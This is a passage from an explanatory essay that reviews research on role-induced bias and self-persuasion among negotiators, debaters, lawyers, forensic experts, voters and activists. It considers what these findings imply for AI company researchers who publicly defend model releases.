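Each student judged what a neutral outsider would consider a fair settlement and guessed how much the judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award, $30,560, earned a $1 bonus. The pair then had half an hour to settle, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 in real money. Each five minutes without agreement cost both sides $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award applied. Students who held out because they overestimated their chances with the judge therefore lost money.

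Across a series of experiments with this case, motorcyclists predicted awards almost twice as large as drivers did. Pairs with very different predictions tended not to settle. In a later run, reported in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), the two predictions differed on average by about $6,600 among pairs who settled and by about $41,800 among pairs who did not. That pattern alone doesn't show that biased beliefs cause deadlock, because stubborn people might both make extreme predictions and refuse to compromise.

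The 1995 experiment addressed this problem by varying when students learned their side. Some learned it before they read the file. Others read the file and made both estimates first, then learned their side just before negotiating. By the time they bargained, everyone knew their side, had read the same pages and faced the same costs. Pairs who had known their sides while reading were more likely to end in deadlock. If having a side merely made people bargain harder, both groups should have settled equally often. The experimenters had expected more deadlock among pairs who knew their sides early because they thought it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate later.

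Learning their sides first also widened the gap between the two students' estimates, by about $26,000 for a fair settlement and $25,500 for the judge's award. Both increases are nearly as large as the actual award. Schwardmann and colleagues convert them to 1.09 and 0.93 standard deviations.

The order of events separates the effects of hard bargaining from those of anything earlier, but does not show exactly when the bias arose. Students who knew their side might have read the file fairly and become optimistic only when they had to write down a number. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a 1992 bargaining study by Thompson and Loewenstein which suggests that the reading itself was biased, because participants in that study remembered the facts of the dispute selectively.

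Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. The effects on the two estimates were 0.65 and 0.39 standard deviations, about half the original size on average. Pairs who knew their sides first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than before. A Bayesian analysis comparing the original finding with no effect assigned most of the credibility to no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication successful and attributed the drop in settlements to students giving too much weight to the legal arguments on their own side.

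The effect on people's beliefs therefore looks better established than the effect on whether they settled. The effect on beliefs is also the one that matters for a spokesperson, who has no settlement to negotiate.

### Four debating tournaments

Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether self-persuasion also occurs among people who argue well and often. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The Munich and Rotterdam tournaments took place in person in 2019, and the Amsterdam and London tournaments online during the pandemic. The debaters were about 21 years old on average and had been debating for more than two years.

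In each round, organisers announced a motion and randomly assigned two teams of two to propose it and two to oppose it. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. Each debate lasted about an hour. The debaters answered one survey just before they began speaking and another after the debate, but before hearing who had won. Over the four tournaments they completed 4,854 surveys on 19 motions.

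One motion regretted the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement, and it illustrates the three measures:

- For factual belief, debaters estimated the probability that a statement useful to one side was true. The statement here was that more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.
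- For confidence, they estimated the probability that teams proposing the motion would win at least half of the debates taking place in other rooms. Leaving out their own debate meant that they were judging the strength of the case and not their own skill.
- For donations, they divided up to €10 of the researchers' money between a neutral charity and one that campaigned for free movement.

The future proposers and opponents held the same factual beliefs before the tournaments began, but their beliefs differed after 15 minutes of preparation. The table shows the gap between the two sides, with positive numbers meaning that each side leaned towards its own case.

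| Measure | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual belief (0–100) | 7.2 points (0.26 standard deviations) | 5.1 points |
| Confidence (0–100) | 5.9 points (0.23 standard deviations) | 7.9 points, online tournaments only |
| Donation (nine steps) | 0.10 of a step (0.05 standard deviations) | 0.20 of a step |

Only the second gap in donations was statistically significant. Debaters seem to have changed their minds about facts and the strength of the arguments more readily than about which causes deserved money.

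These figures compare people who argued opposite sides, so they overstate how far any one person moved. The online tournaments' adjudicators, who had no side, also answered the factual questions. On a scale where higher numbers favoured the proposers, adjudicators averaged 54.6, proposers 60.5 and opponents 51.5. Each side had apparently drifted a few points towards its own case. A spokesperson should be compared with a colleague who never argued, and on these results the two would differ by roughly half the gap in the table.

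The effects were also much smaller than in the laboratory. Schwardmann and colleagues averaged their three measures and got 0.18 standard deviations, about a fifth of the average in seven earlier studies. They suggest that journals favoured striking results and that laboratory researchers picked topics with plenty of room for bias. At the tournaments, the effect on factual belief varied by topic, from −0.28 to 0.83 standard deviations across the 15 motions for which they published separate results, so the effect for a single issue such as AI release policy could be well above or below the average.

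### Paying for accurate answers

To discourage debaters from simply giving the answer that suited their side, Schwardmann and colleagues paid them for accuracy. Each estimate bought a chance of winning a cash prize. If *r* is the percentage the debater reported, and *R* is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, then

chance of winning = 1 − (*R* − *r*/100)²

Suppose a debater thinks a statement is 60 percent likely to be true. If they report 60, their chance of winning is 0.84 if the statement is true and 0.64 if it is false. If they exaggerate and report 80, the chances are 0.96 and 0.36. By their own reckoning, their overall chances are

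honest report: 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76

exaggerated report: 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.72

The prize at the in-person tournaments was €30, so the exaggeration would cost €1.20 on average if that answer was the one drawn for payment. An honest report always gives the best chance of winning the prize.

However, the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so small exaggerations cost almost nothing. A debater who shaded an answer by 3.5 points, half the gap the researchers found, would lower their chance of winning by about an eighth of a percentage point, which is worth 6 cents even with a €50 prize. The payments therefore gave debaters good reason to avoid large exaggerations, but little reason to avoid small ones made out of loyalty to their side.

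Other checks make mere loyalty a less likely explanation. When asked at the end what the research was about, 19 percent of those who answered guessed something close to self-persuasion. Excluding them left the gaps before the debate almost unchanged, at 6.9 points on facts and 5.7 on confidence. Debaters also gave a more balanced count of the arguments on each side after the debate than before it, which people determined to defend their position in front of a researcher would not do.

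### What did not remove the gap

After an hour of opposing argument, the gap between the two sides on facts had not shrunk by more than chance could explain. The study had about a 79 percent chance of detecting a halving of that gap, so it could easily have missed a smaller reduction. Debaters did listen, since the average number of arguments they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The gap on confidence appears to grow by 2 points in the table, but about half of that is only because the second figure leaves out the in-person tournaments. In the online tournaments, the confidence gap was already 6.9 points before the debate, and the rise from there could have been due to chance.

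The debate seemed to soften disagreements that debaters had brought with them. Beforehand, debaters whose politics matched the motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe facts that supported it. Afterwards, the gap was only 1.4 points. Many debaters had just argued against their own politics. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement persists when people keep arguing for the same side, as a spokesperson does.

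At the online tournaments, the researchers randomly varied the accuracy prize between €5 and €50. The gap on facts was 7.5 points with the €5 prize and 8.1 with the €50 prize. The gap on confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but that drop could have been due to chance. A small distortion cost little even with the €50 prize, so this result does not show that people would stay biased when accuracy really mattered to them.

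Debaters with more than the median number of years in debating had a smaller factual gap than the rest, about 4 points compared with 10. Their confidence gap was about 6 points, the same as everyone else's, and they still overrated whichever case they had drawn. Experience may not have caused the smaller factual gap, since people who are less prone to bias may stay in debating longer.

Debaters also know about the effect. Schwardmann and colleagues offered the online adjudicators, who were experienced debaters, a prize for predicting the two sides' average answers. The adjudicators expected a gap of 10.5 points on facts, when the real one was 7.8, and they were almost exactly right about confidence. They also predicted, with some success, which motions would produce the largest gaps. In the lawsuit experiments, telling negotiators about the bias did not reduce it. According to Babcock and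 colleagues, negotiators who knew about it expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Having them list weaknesses in their own case worked much better, as discussed in a later section.

One-sided preparation explains some of the bias. On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. In a statistical analysis, this imbalance accounted for 14 percent of the effect on factual belief, 44 percent of the effect on confidence, and 58 percent of the effect on donations, though the effect on donations was barely distinguishable from zero. The analysis assumes that nothing else influenced both the arguments people thought of and their later beliefs, which is hard to verify. Still, the results suggest that biased scanning matters more for judging the strength of a case than for judging isolated facts.

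### Expecting to persuade someone

The debaters had already prepared a case when they answered the first survey. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether knowing that one will have to persuade somebody is enough to cause self-persuasion. In their experiment, outlined in an earlier section, people took an intelligence test, and some learned that they could later earn money by convincing others that they had done well.

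The 288 participants privately estimated their chance of having scored in the top two of a group of four, and were paid more for accurate estimates. Those who expected to persuade someone put their chance at 62.0 percent on average, and the rest put theirs at 57.8 percent. The difference was not statistically significant without one very pessimistic person in the second group, so Schwardmann and van der Weele ran a second experiment with 400 people. They found a larger difference, 60.8 percent against 54.4. Combining the two experiments gives the effect of about 0.3 standard deviations mentioned earlier.

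They also tested whether confidence made people more persuasive. Before meeting the people they had to convince, participants received a hint about their result that was right three times out of four, so luck made some more confident than others with the same result. Participants could say only one sentence to their listeners, stating how likely they were to be in the top two. Even so, each extra percentage point of confidence raised the listeners' estimate of that likelihood by about 0.3 points. Confidence gave no detectable advantage with listeners who had first taken a short course in spotting lies.

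Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in a similar experiment. People who expected to persuade others overestimated their performance more, looked for flattering feedback when they could, and became more persuasive as a result. Schwardmann and colleagues put the effect on beliefs in that experiment at only 0.11 standard deviations. One of the researchers, William von Hippel, helped develop the theory of self-deception that the experiment tested.

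At the tournaments, too, debaters whose earlier beliefs matched the side they drew scored slightly higher, though the evidence for this was weak. A researcher who agrees to an interview may become surer of the company's case and, if conviction helps people perform, do better and receive more invitations. The company's most frequent speakers would then be unusually confident partly because confident speakers are invited back more often.

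### From debaters to company spokespeople

Self-persuasion is probably stronger in employees than in debaters, because an employee may argue one side of one question for years, while debaters draw a new topic and side every round. Debaters regularly practice seeing a case from the other side, and they have little reason to become attached to a position they will drop within the hour. An employee's colleagues, reputation and daily work all reinforce the same position.

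Other differences probably make the effect smaller for spokespeople. The debaters' factual beliefs favoured neither side on average before they drew one, but most spokespeople already agree with their employer and have less room to move in its direction. Debaters also had to guess at obscure statistics they couldn't check. A researcher who has read a model's test results is unlikely to misjudge them by 7 points after giving an interview. Judging whether those results justified the release is more like judging the strength of a case, and experience did not protect the debaters from self-persuasion there. But their experience was in debating rather than in the subject, so expertise in the subject might protect people more.

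Criticism could correct an AI researcher's bias less than a debater's, or more. A debater faces an hour of rebuttal from trained opponents, and many podcast hosts are much gentler, so an interview is unlikely to correct a bias that a debate didn't. But over several years an AI researcher will see some of what happens after each release, while a debater never finds out whether a policy worked. Those events may be harder to argue away than an opponent's speech.

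### How long the effect lasts

At the end of the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues asked 254 debaters again about the facts behind all five motions they had debated. Most of those debates had taken place the day before. The gap on facts was 4.1 points, about 80 percent of what it had been right after the debates, even though the debaters had since debated other motions. The researchers did not survey them after the tournaments, and they say the effect of long-lasting persuasion goals is an open question.

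*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) describes an exercise with 391 law students, some of whom argued for the government in a mock Supreme Court case and others for the defendant. Afterwards, more than half of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's. Reminding students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

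The bias was no larger, and if anything smaller, among students who had known their side for five days than among those who had known it for about half an hour. But the five-day group also came from a single semester, read a much longer extract from the case and argued for longer. Spamann also cites experiments by Engel and Glöckner in which the bias persisted after people had given up their role.

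Some people argue one side for years. In a 1996 study, Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein asked teachers' unions and school boards which other districts were comparable to theirs for setting pay. The two sides' answers differed in self-serving ways, and these differences were related to breakdowns in bargaining. Experience therefore does not seem to remove the bias. But people choose whether to work for a union or a school board, and as Autor notes, the respondents may have answered strategically.

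The next-day result at the tournaments is compatible with very different long-term effects on a spokesperson, depending on how the shift fades. Suppose each defence shifts a belief by 3.5 points and a fifth of what remains of a shift fades every day. Half of the shift would then be gone in about three days, and someone who gave one interview a week would never drift much beyond 4 points. Someone who argued the company's case every day would level off at about 17 points if each defence added as much as the first. That figure is probably too high, since people are likely to run out of new arguments. If instead a fifth fades on the first day and the rest stays, even occasional interviews could add up over the years.

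## Lawyers and hired expert witnesses

Lawyers have a stronger practical reason than debaters to stay detached, because a lawyer who overrates a case may advise a client to turn down a good settlement, while a debater may lose only a small prize. Frenkel and Stark (2015), in *Improving Lawyers' Judgment*, find little evidence that law school teaches this detachment, though many people think it does because students spend years asking whether judges decided past cases correctly. In the mock lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, for example, law students predicted the outcome no more accurately than undergraduates did.

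### Forecasts in real cases

Practising lawyers are often too optimistic about their cases. UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds* describes a survey of 481 American lawyers with cases due for trial in six to twelve months. Each lawyer named the minimum result they would consider a win and estimated their chance of achieving it. The outcome fell short of that goal in 44 percent of cases. Lawyers who had been 86 to 100 percent confident succeeded only about 70 percent of the time.

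Experience does not seem to help much. Frenkel and Stark discuss a 2008 study of more than 2,000 California cases that went to trial. In 61 percent of them, the plaintiff had rejected an offer at least about as good as the eventual result. Defendants made the same mistake in only 24 percent of cases, but their mistakes cost an average of $1.14 million, compared with $43,100 for plaintiffs. The lawyers' years of experience made no appreciable difference. However, clients have the final say on settlements, and some go to trial on principle or to avoid setting a costly example.

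These studies do not show that representing a client causes the optimism. People are overconfident about many things, and lawyers usually choose their field and firm, and often their clients. Someone who thinks employers usually treat workers badly may become a lawyer for workers and overrate clients' cases from the start.

### Law students who argued an assigned side

Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, avoided this problem by studying moot courts, in which students argue an invented appeal for a side they did not choose. At four American law schools over two years, students overwhelmingly concluded that the law favoured their side. Spamann notes that the assignment was effectively random at three of the schools, and that the median student had spent over 30 hours on the case. Baratz (2013), a law student who summarised the study in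 *Attorneys Beware*, reports that students who spent more time on the case were not more biased, much as in Spamann's own exercise.

Legal writing instructors also rated the overconfident students' performance lower. Confidence helped people in the experiment on intelligence tests, but a legal argument has to anticipate objections, which is harder for someone who sees no merit in them. Alternatively, weaker students may have been worse at both judging the case and arguing it. If overconfidence harms the argument, a company's most convinced researchers may do well on a friendly podcast but poorly in front of a well-informed committee.

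Some people are more prone to the bias than others. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, had 468 students from 12 law schools act for one side or the other in a personal injury case. The bias was stronger in students who generally preferred a clear answer to ambiguity. Spamann points out that the average gap of 30 points between the two sides' predictions would be possible even if 70 percent of the students had no bias. We could therefore infer little about any one AI company spokesperson from a similar average.

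### Predicting a verdict after the role has ended

Moot court students might keep defending their side in a survey out of loyalty. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, tried to remove any reason for doing so. They asked 149 students of various subjects in Bonn to imagine interning for either the prosecution or the defence. The defendant, Hans, was accused of stealing money from his company's safe. A technician was at least 95 percent sure he had seen Hans hurrying out of the accountant's office, but someone else had seen Hans soon afterwards somewhere hard to reach in that time.

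The students spent 20 minutes outlining a speech for their side, which they never gave. They then predicted how a real court had ruled on the same file, and earned €5 if they were right. Sixty-four percent of the students who had worked for the prosecution predicted a conviction, compared with 50 percent of those who had worked for the defence. Three of the four judges whom Engel and Glöckner had consulted would have convicted Hans.

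In a second experiment, with 92 students, the prize was €100, but only one in ten predictions counted for payment, so a correct answer was worth €10 on average. The corresponding figures were 56 and 40 percent, so the gap was no smaller than in the first experiment.

Engel and Glöckner used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. On the more usual two-sided test, neither gap is statistically significant. Combining the two experiments gives a gap of about 15 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time. A third experiment, on plea bargaining, had only 29 students, so it adds little evidence.

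Students in both roles looked up the evidence for and against Hans about equally often, so a one-sided search does not explain the gap. They differed in how much weight they gave to what they read. Engel and Glöckner had asked them beforehand to judge similar evidence in everyday stories, such as how far to trust a bystander who was 95 percent sure who had brought a colleague flowers. At the end, students rated the matching evidence in the case, on a scale from −500 to 500:

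| Role | Change in rating of evidence for guilt | Change in rating of evidence for innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | +10 | −125 |
| Defence | −55 | −16 |

Students mostly lowered their ratings of the other side's evidence and barely changed those of their own. Engel and Glöckner think people settle on a coherent story of what happened and then play down whatever does not fit it. In their statistical analysis, these changes in ratings accounted for the whole effect of the role. But students gave their final ratings after predicting the verdict, so they may have been justifying a prediction they had reached some other way.

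Students who took longer over their prediction showed no clear bias, but they may have been less biased to begin with. Longer thought may not have removed the bias, since the larger prize raised the average time from about 24 seconds to about 40 without narrowing the gap.

An AI researcher who defends a release in an interview and then writes an internal assessment of the same model is in a similar position to these students. The researcher is no longer advocating and has every reason to be accurate, but may still give too little weight to the critics' evidence. Engel and Glöckner cite other research in which such shifts faded after a while, so an assessment written weeks later might be less affected.

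### Practising lawyers with an imaginary client

Engel and Glöckner studied students, but *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports two experiments, each with 200 practising lawyers. According to *Reporting Summary* (Melnikoff, 2020), a survey company found the lawyers through public employment records.

The lawyers read that the chemical company Ineos USA was suing a former employee, called Harrison West in the materials, over a book said to contain its trade secrets. Half of the lawyers imagined being hired by West, and the other half by Ineos. In the first experiment, they wrote about what they would find most fulfilling about representing their client, but they never argued the case. They then judged how much various good and bad deeds, such as returning extra change or stealing an unlocked bike, reflected West's true self.

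West's lawyers thought the good deeds reflected his character better than the bad ones did, while Ineos's lawyers leaned slightly the other way. The published statistics convert to an effect size (*d*) of about 0.67. In the second experiment, lawyers could win $200 in a lottery if they correctly guessed whether West had stolen the secrets, and *d* was about 0.42. The prize may not explain the drop, since the second experiment also described the accusation more cautiously. The prize also didn't reward accurate judgments of West's character, so the result is weak evidence about whether money can correct those judgments.

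Three of Melnikoff and Strohminger's experiments with members of the public produced figures of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Those people read about different cases, so the comparison is loose, but legal training does not seem to have protected much against the bias. Melnikoff and Strohminger conclude that the bias is automatic, meaning that people cannot prevent it just by deciding to be fair.

Like Greenwald's students, these lawyers changed their views before they had argued anything. Agreeing to defend a release might also give a researcher a better opinion of the executives who approved it. The effect would probably be smaller than in the experiments, because the lawyers were judging a stranger from a few sentences, while the researcher may have worked with those executives for years.

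### Experts who thought they knew who had hired them

A company researcher on a podcast is more like an expert witness than a lawyer, because listeners expect an expert to report what the evidence shows rather than take the side of whoever is paying, as a lawyer would.

In 2013, the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues published an experiment with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. They paid these experts to assess the same offenders from the same case files, but led some to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments:

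- The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised has 20 items, each scored from 0 to 2. Many of them, such as lack of remorse, require the expert to interpret someone's behaviour and personality.
- The Static-99R estimates the risk that a man will commit another sexual offence. Its ten items are mostly matters of record, such as his age and previous convictions.

Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defense. On the psychopathy checklist, the gap varied by offender and reached a *d* of about 0.85. On the Static-99R, the largest gap was roughly half that.

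The instrument that left more to the expert's judgment was therefore affected more. An AI company's evidence also varies in how much judgment it requires. The number of dangerous requests a model refused in a test is largely a matter of record, though someone has to decide what counts as a refusal. Interviewers usually want to know whether the model's safeguards are good enough for release, which is a matter of judgment.

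Stark and Milyavsky cite later work by Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter on the same problem, known as adversarial allegiance. In their 2016 experiment, about 100 experts on suggestive questioning reviewed a police interview with a child. The experts' planned testimony favoured the side that had hired them only when the police had avoided leading questions. Experts were also more willing to testify for the side the interview supported, so those who can turn down work may end up on the side they already find more convincing.

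### Choosing, shading and believing

Opposing experts in real trials may disagree for three reasons. A lawyer can consult several experts and call the one with the most helpful opinion. An expert can also misreport a score, privately thinking that an offender scores 24 on the checklist but writing 27 because the client would prefer it. Or the expert can come to believe that 27 is right, and only this counts as self-persuasion.

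The studies differ in which of the first two explanations they exclude:

| People studied | Could they have picked the side they agreed with? | Could they have shaded their answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers in real cases | Yes | Unlikely, since the client gained nothing from the survey |
| Eigen and Listokin's law students | Not at three of the four schools | Possibly, out of loyalty |
| Engel and Glöckner's students | No | Unlikely, since they were paid for accuracy after the role had ended |
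| Melnikoff and Strohminger's lawyers | No | Possibly, if they were playing the part they had been asked to imagine |
| Murrie's forensic experts | No | Yes, since the scores were their work for the supposed client |

The experiment closest to an AI researcher's situation is therefore weak evidence of self-persuasion specifically. Murrie and colleagues showed that the apparent client changed the scores, but the experts may have known they were favoring the client. The payments in Engel and Glöckner's experiment make a change of belief more likely there, but the participants were students with no expertise. A stronger test would ask forensic experts for a second, confidential score after their work for the client had ended, and pay them for matching a neutral panel's score.

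At an AI company, a researcher who knowingly shades the truth in interviews can still warn colleagues honestly, but one who has come to believe the public version cannot. If the company instead picks spokespeople who already agree with its position, their warnings are no worse than before they took the role, but the company also needs to hear from other staff.

### Duty to the court and cross-examination

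Lawyers can reply that courts do not need advocates to be detached. Professional rules forbid lawyers from knowingly misleading a court, and English courts require expert witnesses to put their duty to the court above any obligation to whoever pays them. The other side can question the expert and call its own, and then a judge or jury decides. If both sides exaggerate by about the same amount, someone who hears both may still reach a sensible conclusion.

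The duty of honesty mainly restrains experts from deliberately slanting their testimony. An expert who sincerely believes an inflated score breaks no rule by reporting it. Cross-examination is a better safeguard against sincere bias because it tests the expert's reasons, but it works only if the opponent has the relevant documents and the skill to use them. It also comes too late for many decisions. Spamann stresses that lawyers must predict outcomes to advise their clients, and much of that advice comes before anyone has tested the case in court.

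An AI company spokesperson works under weaker versions of these safeguards. Knowingly lying to the United States Congress is a crime, but being wrong in good faith is not. A committee can invite critics to testify alongside the company, but those critics have rarely seen its internal test results. A podcast host usually has no opposing expert present and no power to demand documents. Outside researchers can check what the company said about a model by testing it, but only after its release.

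Courts also separate the person who argues from the person who decides, but an AI company might ask the researcher who publicly defended its last release whether the next model is safe enough. Unless the company assigns someone to argue against release, that researcher's advice may face less opposition than a lawyer's argument would in court.

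## How public political acts change later attitudes

Most laboratory researchers measure attitudes within minutes of participants giving a speech or writing an essay. Economists and political scientists have looked for changes that last months or years by studying people who voted, joined a party, marched or canvassed. These people mostly acted on views they already held, as company spokespeople do.

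People who already have strong opinions are more likely to vote, so the better studies use something unrelated to opinions that made some people more likely to act, such as their date of birth or a letter sent to people chosen at random.

### Just old enough to vote

Americans who turn 18 shortly before a presidential election can vote in it, while those who turn 18 shortly afterwards must wait four years to vote for president. Washington and Mullainathan (2009), in *Sticking with Your Vote*, used this rule to compare young people's opinions of the president two years after the election. Those who had been old enough to vote held opinions two to three times as polarised as those of similar people who had been too young. The gap between supporters of the president's party and everyone else was about 9.3 points wider in the older group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

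Only about 48 percent of the young people who could vote did so. If being eligible changed the opinions of voters alone, the effect on each voter must have been about twice as large:

9.3 / 0.48 ≈ 19 points

That is a large effect for one secret vote, so other differences may have contributed. The eligible group was slightly older, and people who know they can vote have more reason to follow a campaign. Washington and Mullainathan also compared people's opinions of senators elected in presidential years, when turnout is high, with their opinions of those elected in other years, and found smaller effects.

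### Four years later

In *Correcting Mistakes*, the economist Mikael Elinder (2009) asked whether the polarisation lasts until people can vote again. He used the same age rule but looked at surveys from just before the next election. The surveys covered American presidential elections from 1980 to 2000 and Swedish elections, held every three or four years, from 1979 to 2002. The Swedish data offer a cleaner test because roughly 80 to 90 percent of first-time voters turned out.

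The table shows how much wider the gap was among people who had been old enough to vote in the previous election. The Swedish figures are for the prime minister's party and are converted to the American scale.

| Survey just before the next election | People | Extra gap (0–100 scale) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, narrow age range | 632 | 1.8 | −5.4 to 9.1 |
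| United States, wider age range | 901 | 2.2 | −3.8 to 8.3 |
| Sweden, narrow age range | 556 | −1.3 | −8.0 to 5.5 |
| Sweden, wider age range | 847 | −1.2 | −6.6 to 4.3 |

Elinder concludes that voting has no effect on attitudes by the time of the next election. The Swedish figures support this fairly well, since even the upper ends of the intervals are well below 9.3. The American figures are less decisive because they are compatible with an effect half the original size. However, Elinder also tried twelve other measures of how Americans saw the president, such as whether he was a good leader, and ten of them leaned in the opposite direction to what dissonance theory predicts.

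Nobody in these analyses measured Swedish attitudes two years after an election, so Swedes may have become more polarised and then recovered, or never changed at all. For the Americans, Elinder suggests that the bias may fade slowly, or that people may drop it when they have to make another decision and are willing to admit that they chose badly last time.

If people reconsider when a new decision approaches, a researcher at an AI company who defended the last release might judge the next one fairly. If the bias only fades with time, the researcher's judgement would depend on how recently they had defended the company. Even in the first case, a researcher who changes sides has to contradict their own recorded interviews, whereas a voter can switch parties without telling anyone.

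### A letter about party registration

Registering with a party is a more formal commitment than voting, and it goes on a state record. In *Party Affiliation, Partisanship, and Political Beliefs*, Gerber, Huber and Washington (2009) used a letter to make some people more likely to register. In January 2008 they surveyed Connecticut voters who belonged to no party, including 1,540 who called themselves independent but felt closer to the Democrats or the Republicans. They then sent a random half a registration form and a letter, favouring neither party, which explained that only registered party members could vote in the coming presidential primary.

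Just under 500 of the 1,540 people answered a second survey in June. Among them, the letter raised registration with the party they already leaned towards by 7.2 percentage points. It also made them about 7 or 8 points more likely to say they thought of themselves as a Democrat or a Republican.

Their judgements of politics also became more partisan. Gerber and colleagues combined four answers, including how people planned to vote in November and what they thought of each party, into an index. The letter moved the index 0.29 points, or 0.17 standard deviations, towards the person's own side. On a two-sided test, chance would produce a difference that large about 4 percent of the time. Opinions on the Iraq war, taxing the rich and the state of the economy did not detectably change. Gerber and colleagues point out that people had probably already made up their minds on these well-known issues,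 and that any effect on them might take longer to appear.

The size of the effect is hard to explain if only registering mattered. The letter led about 7 in 100 people to register, so to raise the average by 0.29 points on their own, each of them would have had to move by

0.29 / 0.072 ≈ 4 points

That is more than two standard deviations. The estimate may be too high by chance, or the letter may have changed people who read it and thought about which party they preferred but never sent in the form. The second possibility is supported by the result for 210 people who had felt close to neither party. Those who got the letter were about 9 to 12 points more likely to remain independent in June, although they had no new membership to justify. The evidence for this is weak, but Tesser's experiments also suggest that thinking about an opinion can be enough to strengthen it.

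### Paying students to count a crowd

Until 2020, Hong Kong's opposition held a march every 1 July to demand political rights. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) studied 849 students at one of the city's universities. Before the 2017 march, they offered HK$350 to a random 45 percent of the students to send in information from the march that would help estimate the crowd's size. They made some of the others a similar offer to report how crowded metro stations were on a different weekend, so that the payment itself would not explain any difference between the groups.

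About 1 percent of the students without the protest offer marched in 2017, and the offer raised attendance by about 10 percentage points. A year later, when no payment was available, students who had received the original offer were still about 5 points more likely to attend. This later increase appeared only when at least half of the participating students in the same subject and year had also received the offer. Bursztyn and colleagues had varied that proportion at random, so the pattern cannot be explained just by activists choosing the same courses.

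The marches had a clearer effect on students' behavior than on their views. Just after the 2017 march, students who had received the offer held slightly more anti-authoritarian preferences, by 0.13 standard deviations. Just before the 2018 march, the difference was 0.09, which could easily have been due to chance. Their beliefs about Hong Kong's political future did not clearly change at either time.

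In a March 2020 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues wrote that beliefs and preferences "are unaffected", but in the published version they say only that they cannot rule out a role for them. The later wording is more accurate because the experiment could have missed a large change in the people who marched. Only about one student in ten marched because of the offer. If marching had shifted each of those students by half a standard deviation, the average for everyone offered payment would have risen by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the margin of error was more than three times that.

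### Canvassers who listened

Unlike voting, registering or marching, canvassing requires people to argue for a position to strangers, often many times. In *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists* (2022), Kalla and Broockman surveyed 150 paid canvassers before training and again after their work had ended. Two campaigns, with 23 canvassers each, argued for more welcoming attitudes towards undocumented immigrants. The third, with 104, tried to persuade Republican-leaning voters to support Joe Biden in 2020.

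The canvassers came to feel warmer towards the people they had been trying to persuade. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average rating of Donald Trump's supporters rose by 4.5 points from 17.9, and their rating of Republican voters rose by 3.8 points from 30.6. Their feelings about their own side did not noticeably change. The typical canvasser answered the second survey 23 days after their last conversation in one immigration campaign and 7 days after it in the other.

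These campaigns trained canvassers to ask voters for their opinions and experiences, and voters told a personal story in 74 percent of the conversations. About a quarter of the Biden campaign canvassers who said what had surprised them described an emotional connection with someone on the other side. Kalla and Broockman stress that their findings probably would not apply to campaigns without this kind of exchange.

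The canvassing study had no comparison group of similar activists who did not canvass. The researchers argue that hostility between parties usually rises during elections, so the canvassers would not have become less hostile on their own. *Elections Reduce Activists' Animus*, a Romanian study, gives some reason to doubt this. It summarises a survey of members of a new party, with 8,300 responses from before and after the 2020 election. Members' hostility towards other parties fell over the election, but meeting rival activists on election day did not explain the fall.

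Kalla and Broockman reported how canvassers felt about other people, but not whether they had become more convinced of their views on immigration or Biden. Someone can come to like their opponents more while also becoming surer that those opponents are wrong. The study is therefore weak evidence about self-persuasion, even though canvassing is more like a spokesperson's work than voting is.

### Acting, company, information and identity

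Random assignment shows that the Connecticut letter and the Hong Kong payment had effects, but each changed several things at once. Someone who marches has acted on a belief, spent an afternoon with people who share it, perhaps heard new facts, and may now think of themselves as a protester. Any of these could change their later attitudes.

New information is the easiest of the four explanations to check. In June, Gerber and colleagues asked people about contact from campaigns, and those who had received the letter reported no more contact than the rest. The state also didn't update its voter records until late April, so campaigns had little time to find the new members. Party mailings are therefore an unlikely explanation for the change in Connecticut. Washington and Mullainathan's comparison doesn't rule out new information, since young people who could vote may have learned more about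 the candidates.

In Hong Kong, marching with classmates seems to have mattered more than the act of marching itself. Students whose classmates had not received the offer did not come back the following year, as they should have if the act itself had created a lasting commitment. Students who had marched with classmates were also more likely to report new or closer friendships with politically active people, though the differences were only a few percentage points and some of these friendships may have formed at the second march.

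In the Connecticut experiment, the effect of identity is almost impossible to separate from the effect of acting, because registering with a party means joining a group. The results look more like loyalty than persuasion by arguments. People rated their own side more favourably but did not change their minds about taxes or the war, as one would expect if they had not been thinking up reasons for their party's policies that spring.

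### What carries over to AI company staff

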